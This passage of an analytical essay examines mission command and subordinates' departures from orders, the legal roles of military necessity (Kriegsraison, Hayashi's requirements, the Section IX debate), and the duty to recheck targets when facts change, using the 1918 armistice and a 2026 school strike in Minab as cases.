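Simhoni's departure served the aim of beating the Egyptians in Sinai, and it gained ground. But he could not easily see the possible harm, which was that an early armoured attack might have shown Egypt that this was an invasion while its air force could still bomb Israeli cities. An officer weighing the risk of desynchronisation usually thinks about the units on either side of him, but here the operation was out of step with two foreign governments.

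Other departures from orders went worse. Ariel Sharon, who commanded a paratroop brigade, had permission to send a patrol into the Mitla Pass, but he sent a much larger force. It drove into an ambush, and 38 of his soldiers died. The brigade did not keep the pass. Elsewhere, Israeli tanks fired on one another by mistake.

Dayan later blamed the heavy emphasis on improvisation and the lack of a strong controlling hand. He wrote that in these conditions "our capacity for misadventure" was limitless. His campaign diary was so frank about his army's errors that it angered many Israelis, according to Time's *100 Hours*. Still, he said that he would rather restrain eager commanders than push reluctant ones, and he did not conclude that he should have controlled his officers more tightly.

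A commander who shares that preference can still reduce the damage by telling subordinates which parts of the plan other people depend on. If the order says "Do not cross before dark, because the aircraft will be bombing until then", an officer can estimate the harm of going early. Dayan could not do this fully because the agreement with Britain and France was secret. When a commander has to hide the reason for a restriction, he should at least tell subordinates that they may not set it aside on their own judgement. Otherwise they will treat it as ordinary detail, and an able officer will find a good local reason to ignore it.

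### Whether armies mean what they say about initiative

Critics complain that armies punish the initiative their manuals praise. Milley made part of this complaint himself when he said that the Army had the right doctrine but that, in practice, "we micromanage and over-specify everything a subordinate has to do". When the Army revised the doctrine in 2019, The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) called the revision the best guide so far but a missed opportunity, because it did not confront an increasingly detailed style of command.

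Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, described in War Room how this style grows. They had analysed 52 student research projects from the U.S. Army War College and found that bureaucracy at home bases was a recurring obstacle to mission command. When something goes wrong, they argued, the Army instinctively writes a checklist and requires the whole chain of command to approve similar decisions in future. For example, soldiers had to fill in a risk-planning worksheet before they travelled on leave. The colonels also reported that senior leaders doubted the competence of the captains and sergeants below them. Orsi and Mundell suspected that the root cause was fear for one's own career.

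A War College scholar quoted by Breaking Defense imagined a subordinate who is cut off from headquarters, uses his initiative, and causes too many casualties or a friendly-fire incident. The scholar asked whether the Army would stand behind him, and admitted that "we tend to punish people". Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders are expected to accept subordinates' good-faith mistakes in training, before the unit goes to war, but the doctrine is less definite about mistakes in combat.

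In this model, fear of punishment can change a commander's decision even if punishment is rare. Suppose B Company's commander expects a failed departure to damage her career, which adds 10 points to the loss, while nobody would blame her for obeying. Departing is now worth 7 − 0.3 × 16, or 2.2, and the confidence she needs to prefer it to complying rises from 38% to 62%. With a long delay, asking is worth 3.15, so she will wait for an answer even though the brigade would be better off if she departed from the order.

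An officer may also be afraid to ask. In *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, Payne retells a story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by checking that everyone understood the mission. They all said yes, then began asking one another for clarification as soon as he left the room. An officer who fears being blamed if she departs from the order and fails, and being embarrassed if she asks about it, will probably carry it out as written.

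Evidence from outside the United States suggests that other militaries have the same problem. In 2022 NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy. For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about the gap between that doctrine and practice. They found that NATO commanders lack some of the means that national armies use to make mission command work. They recommended that commanders get people to read and discuss the doctrine, arrange training that encourages sensible risk-taking, and use simple language. The interviews support the claim that practice lags behind doctrine, but they are not evidence that armies punish initiative, which senior leaders are not the people best placed to report. For *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, Nilsson (2021) surveyed Swedish Army officers and also found the practice "far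 from straightforward".

Some defenders of the armies reply that peacetime paperwork is poor evidence of how units fight. Orsi and Mundell saw a striking difference between the wide latitude that leaders get in the field and the control they face at base. But soldiers spend most of their careers at base, and Milley thought that an army had to practise mission command every day if it wanted to use it in war. A more persuasive defence is that close control can be consistent with mission command. Orsi and Mundell describe a company commander who practises mission command but controls her subordinates closely because they are inexperienced and the mission is complex. A critic therefore cannot conclude from the number of controls in a unit that its commander distrusts initiative.

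When Breaking Defense pressed him, Milley said that an officer who loses a battle should be held accountable, but that he did not want an organisation that tolerated no mistakes. He was right that armies cannot excuse every failure, because subordinates who never had to answer for a bad departure from orders would have less reason to think carefully before making one. It is difficult, though, to hold officers responsible for careless decisions without also punishing careful ones that turned out badly.

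Some armies may be better at mission command than others. In a master's thesis, Berntsen contrasts the U.S. Army, which has struggled with mission command, with the Norwegian military, which he says has mostly achieved it in practice. He assumes Norway's success and does not try to prove it.

Officers can also be too willing to depart from orders. The Strategy Bridge's *Trigger-Happy, Autonomous, and Disobedient* recounts the deployment of a Nordic battalion under Swedish command to the United Nations mission in Bosnia in 1993. The Swedes had a long-standing culture of mission command, which helped them deal with a rigid UN bureaucracy and an unclear mandate. But the battalion's leaders showed the same independence when they disregarded orders from their own government. The government decides what the operation is for, so officers who overrule it cannot appeal to a higher commander's intent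 in the way that a company commander can appeal to her brigade's when she ignores an outdated instruction about a bridge.

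## What military necessity can and cannot justify

B Company's commander is preparing to take the bridge while she waits for an answer about moving south. Two buildings at its eastern end worry her. One is a stone house with an enemy machine gun on the upper floor and a family sheltering in the cellar. The other is an empty barn beside the road that would hide anyone coming to blow up the bridge. Shelling the house and demolishing the barn would both help her carry out her order. Whether military necessity would justify either act depends on the principle's role in law, which lawyers dispute.

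### Three roles for necessity

The role of military necessity that lawyers accept most widely is as a reason behind the rules. States knew when they wrote the law of war that armies have to kill enemy soldiers and destroy their equipment, so the rules allow both. A commander who follows such a rule does not have to prove each time that the killing or destruction was necessary.

Some rules also expressly allow an exception for necessity. Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations, the 1907 treaty rules on land warfare, prohibits destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. Schmitt (2010) gives other examples in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*. An occupying army may destroy certain property only where military operations make this "absolutely necessary", and a state may waive the protection of cultural property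 only where necessity "imperatively requires" it. This wording is much stricter than the American manual's general definition of necessity.

Some lawyers also see necessity as a separate limit, even on force that the specific rules permit. On this view, killing an enemy soldier could be unlawful simply because it was unnecessary. In *Military necessity*, Hayashi (2017) lists the British military manual and the U.S. Navy's legal handbook among the authorities that support this view, although he thinks they are wrong.

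### Why lawyers rejected Kriegsraison

Kriegsraison, the doctrine that the necessities of war override the laws of war, gave military necessity far more power than any of these roles. Schmitt traces it to German writers before the First World War, who thought an army could break the law if this was the only way to avoid severe danger, or if obeying might prevent it from achieving the aims of the war. Hayashi explains that when a rule contained no exception for necessity, they took the omission to mean only that the drafters had thought the rule was usually compatible with necessity. They concluded that necessity prevailed whenever the two conflicted.

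The law of war does not guarantee victory to either side, so a prohibition can still bind an army that cannot win while observing it. In *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013), the philosopher and law professor David Luban reconstructs the opposing argument, which holds that the prohibition has no force in that case because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But an army that would lose by sparing its prisoners can still spare them.

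Kriegsraison would also leave very little law. Soldiers are most tempted to break a rule when breaking it would help them, and this doctrine would let them break it then. The American lawyer Elihu Root said in 1921 that the alternative to abandoning it was "a world without law". The doctrine would make the express exceptions pointless too, because states would have had no reason to write "unless" into Article 23(g) if every rule already contained the same exception.

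After the Second World War, courts including the American tribunal in the Hostages Trial of German generals rejected the doctrine, but similar arguments have come back. According to *Back to the Basics* (Murphy, 2019), trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that necessity might be a defence to targeting civilians. The appeals judges overruled them in 2004 and held that the ban on targeting them is absolute.

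Kriegsraison left each army to judge its own case. A commander would also be judging her own case if she could satisfy an exception just by saying that she had to act. The judges in the Hostages Trial objected that the defendants treated necessity as "a matter to be determined by them". Necessity is partly a factual claim that a measure would serve some military purpose and that less harmful measures would not suffice. Other people can check this claim against what the commander knew. Her statement is good evidence of what she believed, but she may have believed it for bad reasons. Murphy points out that under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, the absence of necessity is part of the definition of several crimes against property, so the court has to decide for itself whether the destruction was necessary.

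### Hayashi's four requirements

Where a rule does contain an exception, a commander needs to know what would satisfy it. Hayashi gives four requirements, and she must meet all of them:

- She takes the measure primarily for a specific military purpose.
- The measure is required to achieve that purpose.
- The purpose itself conforms to the law of war.
- The measure otherwise conforms to the law of war.

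A measure is "required" only if it passes three further tests. It must be relevant to the purpose, it must be the least harmful of the relevant measures reasonably available, and the harm it causes must not be disproportionate to the gain.

Suppose the village is in the enemy's country, so Article 23(g) protects the barn as enemy property. The company commander wants to knock it down so that her soldiers can see and fire along the road, which is a specific military purpose. "Weakening the enemy" would be too general a purpose, and knocking the barn down because its owner had helped the enemy would be punishment.

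She then has to show that demolition is required. If the barn does not block the view of the road, destroying it does not serve her purpose. If it does block the view, she should look for a less harmful option, such as posting two soldiers in the hayloft to watch the road. Demolition is therefore not justified unless the loft is unusable, perhaps because it has no opening on that side. Even then, she would have to compare the gain with the harm. Protecting the crossing may justify the loss of an empty barn, but the loss would be much harder to justify if the village kept its winter food there.

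The purpose is lawful, since an army may defend a bridge it needs. If she wanted a clear view of the road to fire on fleeing villagers, the demolition would be unlawful, however badly she needed it for that.

She must also carry out the demolition lawfully. For example, she could not make prisoners place the explosives or set them off with people inside. The exception in Article 23(g) lifts only the ban on destroying property.

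If she fails any of these requirements, the ordinary ban on destroying enemy property applies again, and in Hayashi's analysis she has broken that ban rather than a general duty to avoid unnecessary acts. He also holds, in *Requirements of Military Necessity in International Humanitarian Law and International Criminal Law* (2010), that an exception counts only if the law provides for it expressly and in advance, so she cannot read one into a rule that has none.

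### Schmitt on the balance inside the rules

Schmitt, a former U.S. Air Force lawyer, explains why a commander cannot use military necessity to override a rule that makes no exception for it. He sees every rule in the law of war as a compromise between military necessity and humanity. States want to be free to fight effectively, but they also want to protect their people, including soldiers. They agree on the terms by treaty or through practice that becomes law. A commander who weighs necessity again counts it twice and changes a compromise that only states may change.

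Schmitt's hardest example is a special forces team that captures an enemy soldier behind the lines. The team cannot finish its mission with a prisoner, and if it releases him he will raise the alarm. It could lawfully have shot him a minute earlier, but the law protects him once he has been captured, even though Schmitt accepts that killing him seems logical. The team must either give up the mission and take him back, or tie him up in a way that lets him eventually get free unharmed.

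Schmitt argues that military necessity can neither excuse an act that a rule forbids nor forbid an act that the rules allow. He says in a footnote that he used to think necessity did limit military operations but has changed his mind. He does not conclude that armies may do whatever no treaty mentions, because the Martens Clause, a provision in the Hague treaties, still keeps people under the protection of custom and the "laws of humanity".

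Hayashi agrees that necessity cannot override a rule that has no exception, but he doubts that every rule is a compromise. If every rule were, nothing could be both militarily necessary and humane. He finds that implausible because treating prisoners well, for instance, can encourage other enemy soldiers to surrender. In *Military Necessity as Normative Indifference* (2013), he adds that humanity may remain a reason against following a rule in rare cases where the rule requires something inhumane. Schmitt would not allow either necessity or humanity to reopen a settled rule.

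### Luban on military and humanitarian lawyers

Luban argues that lawyers disagree systematically about what the rules permit because they start from different places. If the rules already contained the right balance, lawyers should mostly agree. Military lawyers begin with the fact that a war is going on and soldiers have to fight it. They see the law as reducing suffering to what is necessary, and they reject any reading that guarantees one side will lose. Humanitarian lawyers begin with human dignity and treat war as a failure that needs justification at every step. Luban admits that these are stereotypes and that some experts have worked for both sides.

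Military and humanitarian lawyers read gaps in treaties differently because they start from different points. In 1977 states agreed detailed rules to protect civilians in international wars but only brief ones for civil wars. Military lawyers think governments left this gap deliberately, to keep their freedom to act against rebels. Humanitarian lawyers see no reason to protect civilians less from the same shelling in a civil war, and they look for customary law to fill the gap.

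Judges and military lawyers also disagree about how far to trust commanders. In 1995 Croatian artillery fired twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment building where the Croatian army believed the Serb leader Milan Martić was. Trial judges at the Yugoslav tribunal found the risk to civilians excessive, given the slight chance of hitting him. Military lawyers were outraged that the judges had substituted their own estimate of the military advantage for a field commander's. The appeals judges partly agreed, and criticised the trial judges for not assessing the advantage concretely.

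Luban does not think the two groups have to accept this. He argues that necessity, properly understood, already includes the interests of civilians. He criticizes the definition from the Hostages Trial, which permits any lawful force that makes the enemy submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". Read literally, it would let an air force drop unguided bombs on a town because guided ones cost more or would arrive a day later, reasons that Luban calls convenience.

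He prefers the approach that Israel's Supreme Court took in the *Beit Sourik* case of 2004, about the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. The army wanted to run one section over a hill called Jebel Muktam. The judges deferred to the commander's military view that the alternative routes were less secure. They still rejected his route and his claim that it was necessary, because the extra security was too small to justify the extra harm to the people living there.

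The case supports Luban less than he suggests. It concerned the taking of civilian property, which the law allowed only if military necessity required it. Hayashi's test for express exceptions includes a similar comparison, but Luban extends the reasoning to necessity in general. Hayashi cites him as equating necessity with proportionality, and thinks proportionality is better understood as part of the specific rule on attacks.

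### The dispute over Section IX

The sharpest disagreement about necessity as a separate limit began in 2009, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Most of the document is about when civilians who join the fighting lose their protection, but Section IX states that even against people an army may lawfully attack, the kind and degree of force must not exceed "what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances.

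Nils Melzer argued that an army does not have an unlimited right to kill people who have lost their protection from attack. The law leaves many ways of using force unregulated, and he thought the principles of necessity and humanity should guide soldiers in those cases. Definitions in military manuals support this view by restricting force to what the purpose requires. His example was an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who radios target information to an attacking air force. If the opposing army firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra danger to themselves or anyone else, and in that case they should not shoot him. Melzer did not expect soldiers to take additional risks, and he thought the limit would rarely matter in large battles between organised armies.

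W. Hays Parks, a lawyer at the U.S. Department of Defense who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, objected to Section IX in a reply titled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". He argued that the ICRC had convened the experts to discuss who may be attacked, and that few of them knew much about how soldiers use force. He also argued that no treaty or settled practice of states requires soldiers to use the least force possible against enemy fighters. Police work under such a rule, and he thought Section IX applied it to the battlefield.

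The complaints about mandate and expertise are reasons to give the document less authority, but do not show that Section IX is wrong. The legal objection is much stronger, and Schmitt, who also attended the meetings, supports it. He argues that the law already deals with needless killing by protecting people who surrender and by forbidding orders to take no prisoners. In his view, Section IX shifts the burden from the fighter, who could surrender, to the soldier facing him. Hayashi rejects a separate limit for another reason, arguing that the law of war is neutral about which side wins and so has no reason to prohibit an act merely for being militarily useless.

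Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, defended a narrower version of the ICRC's position in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2013. He accepted that soldiers may usually kill enemy fighters without first trying to capture them. But he argued from the drafting history of the modern treaties that killing is unlawful when it is manifestly unnecessary because soldiers could capture the person just as effectively and at no greater risk. He relied partly on the ban on unnecessary suffering and the protection of people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight.

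Schmitt replied in the same issue that the ban on unnecessary suffering does not create a duty to capture. But he agreed that soldiers may not attack someone who is already in their power, even if the person has not formally surrendered. In his rejoinder, Goodman emphasised how much this conceded, since both views would give the same result in many of the cases that troubled him.

Suppose a patrol from B Company finds an enemy sentry asleep on the near bank. If three soldiers are standing over him and his rifle is out of reach, he is probably in their power, and Goodman and Schmitt would both protect him. If the patrol sees him across eighty metres of open ground, capture would be dangerous, and both would allow a shot. If the patrol could creep up on him safely but has not yet done so, Goodman's rule would require capture, while Schmitt would leave the choice to the patrol. There is little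 evidence that states have accepted a duty to capture, so Schmitt probably describes the existing law better, although the moral case for sparing the sentry does not depend on what states have accepted.

### Lazar's moral version

The philosopher Seth Lazar developed a moral account of necessity in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). Roughly, a harm is necessary only if, compared with every less harmful option, the extra protection it offers justifies the extra harm it risks, given each option's chance of success. The person choosing judges this on the evidence available to her, and she weights the harms morally, so that killing a bystander may count for more than failing to save a soldier.

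Lazar's account differs from Section IX because it can require soldiers to choose an option that is somewhat less likely to succeed or somewhat more dangerous for them. It also differs from a proportionality test that compares an act only with doing nothing. An act can be much better than doing nothing and still be unnecessary if a third option is better than both.

B Company's commander can apply this to the house with the machine gun. The gun makes the house a military objective, so she may lawfully attack it, subject to proportionality and to precautions for the family in the cellar. She could shell it or send soldiers to storm it under cover of smoke. Suppose engineers and ambulances are on their way, she cannot warn them, and ten of the people coming will die if the gun stays in action. The ten deaths and the other figures in the table are invented.

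| | Shell the house | Storm the house |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silencing the gun | 90% | 80% |
| Expected deaths on the bridge (chance of failure × 10) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected deaths among the attackers | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected deaths in the cellar | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Ten people would die if the gun were left alone, so shelling is far better than doing nothing. Compared with storming the house, shelling is expected to save one life on the bridge and one among the attackers, but to kill 2.5 more people in the cellar. If every life counts equally, the extra protection does not justify the extra harm, and shelling is unnecessary. Shelling is still the more effective option, which shows why "this gives us the best chance" is not enough to establish necessity.

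The answer can change with the stakes. Let F be the number of people who will die if the gun keeps firing, and w the weight of a civilian death relative to a soldier's. Shelling is necessary on this account only if

0.1F + 1 > 2.5w.

With equal weights (w = 1), F must be more than 15. If a civilian death counts one and a half times as much, F must be more than 27.5. If storming the house had only a 60% chance of working, its total would rise to 5.7, and shelling would become necessary even with ten lives at stake.

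Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international wars, requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. Britain reads "feasible" as practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A humanitarian lawyer would probably say that storming the house is feasible. A military lawyer might answer that this would mean losing one more soldier and doubling the risk of failure, and that the choice is the commander's.

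Both lawyers should ask whether she has considered all her options. For example, she could warn the family by loudspeaker and then shell the house. The gun crew might use the time to move, so suppose the chance of silencing the gun falls to 75%, while expected deaths in the cellar fall to 0.8. The total is then 2.5 + 0.2 + 0.8, or 3.5, lower than for either of the other plans. The Protocol also requires an effective warning before an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one.

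## Checking necessity again when the facts change

The figures for the house with the machine gun were based on the assumption that engineers and ambulances were on their way to the bridge. At 04:30, B Company's commander has reason to doubt this. If nobody is coming, shelling the house would still endanger the family in the cellar without protecting anyone on the bridge.

### How a change of plan removes a justification

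The advantage of an attack often depends on another part of the operation. B Company has a reason to demolish the barn only while the brigade plans to use the bridge. If the whole brigade, including its fuel and ambulances, crosses in the south, demolishing the barn gains nothing. A sentry who had watched the barn all night could not know this, because the change happened at brigade headquarters.

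Even an uncertain change of plan can be enough. Let q be the chance that the engineers and ambulances still come. Suppose, as before, that ten of them will die if they come while the gun is in action, and that the other figures are unchanged.

| Option | Expected deaths | Better than leaving the gun alone if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gun alone | 10q | |
| Shell the house | q + 3.2 | 36% |
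| Storm the house | 2q + 1.7 | 21% |
| Warn the family, then shell | 2.5q + 1.0 | 13% |

When the crossing was certain, shelling without a warning cut the expected deaths from 10 to 4.2. When the chance of a crossing is 30%, it raises them from 3.0 to 3.5. So the commander would have to drop that option well before she was sure nobody was coming. The table assumes she can keep her own soldiers out of the gun's reach in the meantime, which is easier if she no longer has to take the far end of the bridge by 06:00.

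The justification can also come back. If the floating bridge sinks at 05:00 and the brigade turns back north, the gun threatens the crossing again.

### Rules that carry a time condition

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two tests for attacking an object. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The barn might meet both tests at midnight, but by dawn attacking it might no longer offer a definite military advantage.

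The machine gun will almost always remain a military objective, but a change of plan affects proportionality. The advantage of silencing the gun, which is weighed against the danger to the family, is large if it threatens a brigade but small if it threatens an unused road. The time condition in Article 52(2) applies only to objects, not to enemy soldiers.

Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack already ordered or begun if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The preceding paragraph applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but this one does not specify who on the attacking side must act. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, it applies above all to the people carrying out the attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol,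 it declared that the duty extends only to those who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

The treaty also leaves open to whom the mistake must become apparent. The facts may be split between a mortar crew that sees children enter a house and a staff officer who knows that the brigade has changed its plan, with neither aware of what the other knows. If the rule covered only what the crew knew, an army could avoid the duty by telling its crews nothing. The rule makes more sense when read together with the duty in Article 57(2)(a) to do everything feasible to verify a target, which obliges headquarters to pass on what it knows when it can.

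Britain and several other states have declared that they measure military advantage over an attack as a whole, not over its isolated parts. A commander can therefore count what demolishing a barn contributes to a river crossing, but only until the brigade gives up the crossing.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in enemy hands, applies the same idea to detention. A state may intern a foreign civilian on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". The American manual, extracted in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict*, lists this among the rules with necessity built in. Under Article 132, the state must release each internee as soon as the reasons for the internment no longer exist. Suppose the brigade's country occupies the village and interns a telephone engineer because he could warn the enemy column about the crossing. Once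 the column has surrendered, the authorities would need a new reason to keep him.

The Convention also requires regular reviews of internment, even if nobody has noticed a change in the facts. A court or board must reconsider internments on a state's own territory at least twice a year, and an occupying power must review internments in occupied territory periodically, if possible every six months. The rules on attacks set no such schedule, so they depend on somebody noticing that the facts have changed.

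The Fourth Geneva Convention binds every state. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain and most of NATO, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The US Army and Marine Corps' *General Background and Basic Principles of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2019) warns US troops that their allies may therefore have obligations that the United States does not, and may set conditions on what allied troops will do.

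States outside the Protocol must still follow customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. A Red Cross study in 2005 concluded that both the definition of a military objective and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack had become custom. The American government criticised the study's methods, but it uses much the same rules. It has ratified treaties on landmines and incendiary weapons, which govern only those weapons but define a military objective with the same phrase about the circumstances at the time. Its manual discusses cancelling or suspending an attack when new information raises concern about civilian casualties.

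American forces have this duty mainly through the requirement to take "feasible precautions", which the Army and Marine Corps derive from proportionality. The two services deny that military necessity requires minimum force, arguing that this would prolong the fighting. The American position on detention is closer to the Protocol. Out of a sense of legal obligation, the United States applies Article 75 to anyone it detains in an international war. That article requires detention to end once the circumstances that justified it no longer exist, except for people held for crimes.

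### The last morning of the First World War

Allied and German delegates signed an armistice shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November 1918. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied supreme commander, told his armies that fighting would stop at 11 a.m. and that troops must not go beyond the line they had reached by then.

Foch's message announcing the armistice left open what commanders should do in the six hours before it took effect. He had refused a German request to stop fighting during the talks, and on 9 November 1918 he had urged commanders to keep up and speed up their attacks to make the results decisive. General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces, passed on the hour of the armistice but did not cancel the attacks already planned. Foch's instruction not to advance beyond the line reached by that hour may have encouraged some officers to move the line forward while they could.

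American commanders interpreted this very differently. William Wright of the 89th Division attacked the town of Stenay because, he explained afterwards, his men had gone a long time without proper bathing facilities and the town probably had some. His division had about 300 men killed or wounded that morning. William Nicholson, a brigade commander in the 79th Division, ordered no let-up before eleven. Henry Gunther, a private in his brigade, charged a German machine-gun post at 10:59. The Germans tried to wave him back, then shot him. William Haan of the 32nd Division refused a subordinate's request to attack and straighten a dent in the line, because he would not throw away lives on the last morning of the war to tidy up a map.

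In Belgium, the British brigadier Bernard Freyberg had orders to take the bridge at Lessines. He galloped into the town with a squadron of cavalry and captured it about a minute before eleven. The armistice forbade the Germans to damage bridges once it took effect, but they could still have blown this one up at 10:58. Freyberg's attack therefore served a purpose that would still matter after the war. This defence does not work for an attack on Stenay, because the armistice gave the Germans fifteen days to leave occupied France, and the Americans could have walked in after they left.

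The historian Joseph Persico estimated that all sides suffered about 10,900 casualties that day, including about 2,700 deaths. His figures include soldiers hit before the news arrived, so they overstate the losses from the attacks after dawn. But a large share of the men had no say in whether to continue, and some were defenders.

Families complained, and in 1919 a House of Representatives subcommittee investigating War Department spending took up the matter. Pershing answered that he had been following Foch's orders. He argued that nobody could have known whether the Germans were sincere or when they would sign, and that talk of an armistice was no reason for a sensible commander to relax. John Sherburne, who had commanded artillery on the last day, told the subcommittee that the final attacks had wasted lives. According to Persico, a draft report called the losses needless slaughter, but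 the subcommittee dropped the passage after one of its Democrats objected.

Pershing's defence holds for 9 and 10 November. The Marines who crossed the Meuse under fire on the last night did so before anyone had signed, and easing off might have given the Germans a reason to hold out for better terms. His defence does not explain the attacks that continued after his headquarters learned, at about six in the morning on the 11th, when the armistice would begin. From then on, the strongest argument for attacking was that the armistice might fail. It ran for only 36 days at first, and higher ground or a river crossing would have helped if fighting resumed. But the Germans had also agreed to hand over thousands of guns and withdraw behind the Rhine. The Allies would gain far more from those terms than any division could capture by eleven, and a bathhouse in Stenay would be of little use if the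 Germans broke them.

Delay also explains some of the losses. Word had to travel from army to corps to division and then forward on foot, and it reached parts of Nicholson's brigade with about a quarter of an hour left. A company pinned down in the open may lose more men by withdrawing than by going on.

These attacks were probably lawful, at least against soldiers, because the armistice had not yet taken effect and the German troops were still fighting. Some of them might have been unlawful if Goodman's rule against manifestly unnecessary killing were law, but not under Schmitt's reading. Haan could refuse without legal advice because he asked what the attack was for, and by that morning it no longer served a purpose.

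### The school in Minab

The facts that justify an attack can also become outdated over the years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a news agency report from late November, counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media gave 168 dead and that nobody has produced a final figure.

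Most of the evidence points to an American strike. ABC Color reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack in House testimony in May. An initial internal inquiry, first reported by Reuters, also found that American forces were likely responsible. In June President Donald Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. By late November the US government had not formally accepted responsibility or published its findings.

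Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (July 2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base as one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. A record that still treated the school as part of the base in 2026 would have been about ten years out of date.

It is less certain whether such a record caused the strike. The most detailed official account is the September report of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, in The Straits Times, summarises the report. The experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that American forces hit the school and, in doing so, committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They found no sign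 that anyone was using the school for military purposes. In their account, the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, and failed to verify it adequately or to update their targeting information. They judged this worse than negligence because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead.

The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so a stray missile aimed at the compound would not explain the damage. Its report is not binding, and its standard of proof, reasonable grounds, is much lower than a criminal court's. The White House called the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the replies Gulf News reports, neither gave another explanation of how the school came to be hit.

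Other claims come from unnamed sources. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" while building target lists quickly, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. An analyst had reportedly noticed that the site had changed, but the note stayed in a separate tool and never reached the official database used for the strike list. Straight Arrow News reported that American officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

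Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on artificial intelligence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats those findings and quotes sources who said in October that the investigation had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon replied that it was still going on. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of finishing it, but this would not help much if the Pentagon could keep saying that the report was unfinished.

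Old target data very probably played a part. The UN mission, CNN's sources and Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry all say so, though the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same officials. Nobody has shown publicly whether the record for this building carried a warning, or whether the person who approved the strike saw it. The mission's charge of recklessness becomes much stronger if that person did. If the analyst's note stayed in a separate tool, more of the fault lies with whoever allowed the two systems to hold conflicting information about a school.

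The accounts also describe two kinds of fact that can go out of date, how a building is used and whether a commander is inside. A building's use changes over years, so an analyst can check it weeks before a war, but a commander can come or go within an hour, and only someone watching close to the time of the strike can confirm his presence. The Americans may have got both wrong. Even with fresh and accurate intelligence that an officer was inside, they would still have had to weigh the children in the building against the advantage of killing him.

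Old records matter most at the start of a war, when an army draws on a long list of targets at once. Suppose a list has 1,000 buildings and 3% of them change use each year, a figure invented for this example. After one year, 30 records are wrong. After ten years, about 260 are wrong (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%). An officer who approves the whole list because most of it is right would be approving attacks on those 260 buildings too.

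### A procedure for checking again

Whoever approves an attack should write down what the attack is for, which facts it depends on and when each fact was last confirmed. For the barn, B Company's commander might write: "Protects the bridge. Depends on our vehicles using the bridge, last confirmed 22:00, and on the barn being empty, last seen 04:10." This takes a minute, and everyone else can then see which news would matter.

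The commander who approves an attack remains responsible for checking that it is still necessary. NDTV reports that the revised American targeting doctrine likewise makes commanders responsible for timing. But a commander cannot watch every target, so she needs help from people who will learn of a change before she does. An officer who changes the plan should go through the attacks that supported the old plan and confirm or cancel each one. Lower units cannot do this, because they do not know what has changed. Pershing's headquarters could have done it by adding a sentence to the armistice message that cancelled all attacks except those needed to protect troops already in contact.

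The observers nearest the target should report civilians moving in, a gun crew leaving or a flag of surrender, and should have the authority to stop the fire without asking first. Anyone who finds a warning on a target record should have to resolve it, or get a named commander to accept the risk in writing, before the target goes onto a list. According to NDTV, some targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public maps to pick out oddities for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, if the map was up to date.

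A rule that targets must be rechecked has little effect if the people who would recheck them have gone. Straight Arrow News reports that former staff told ProPublica the Pentagon had cut about 90% of its effort to reduce civilian harm. The former staff also said that Central Command's team of ten fell to one before a few posts were filled again.

Necessity should also be checked again after a set time, even if nobody has reported a change, as is done for internees. That time should depend on how fast the fact can change. The location of a factory might need checking only once a year, while a report that a house is empty may be worthless after twenty minutes.

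How late a check can still make a difference depends on the weapon.

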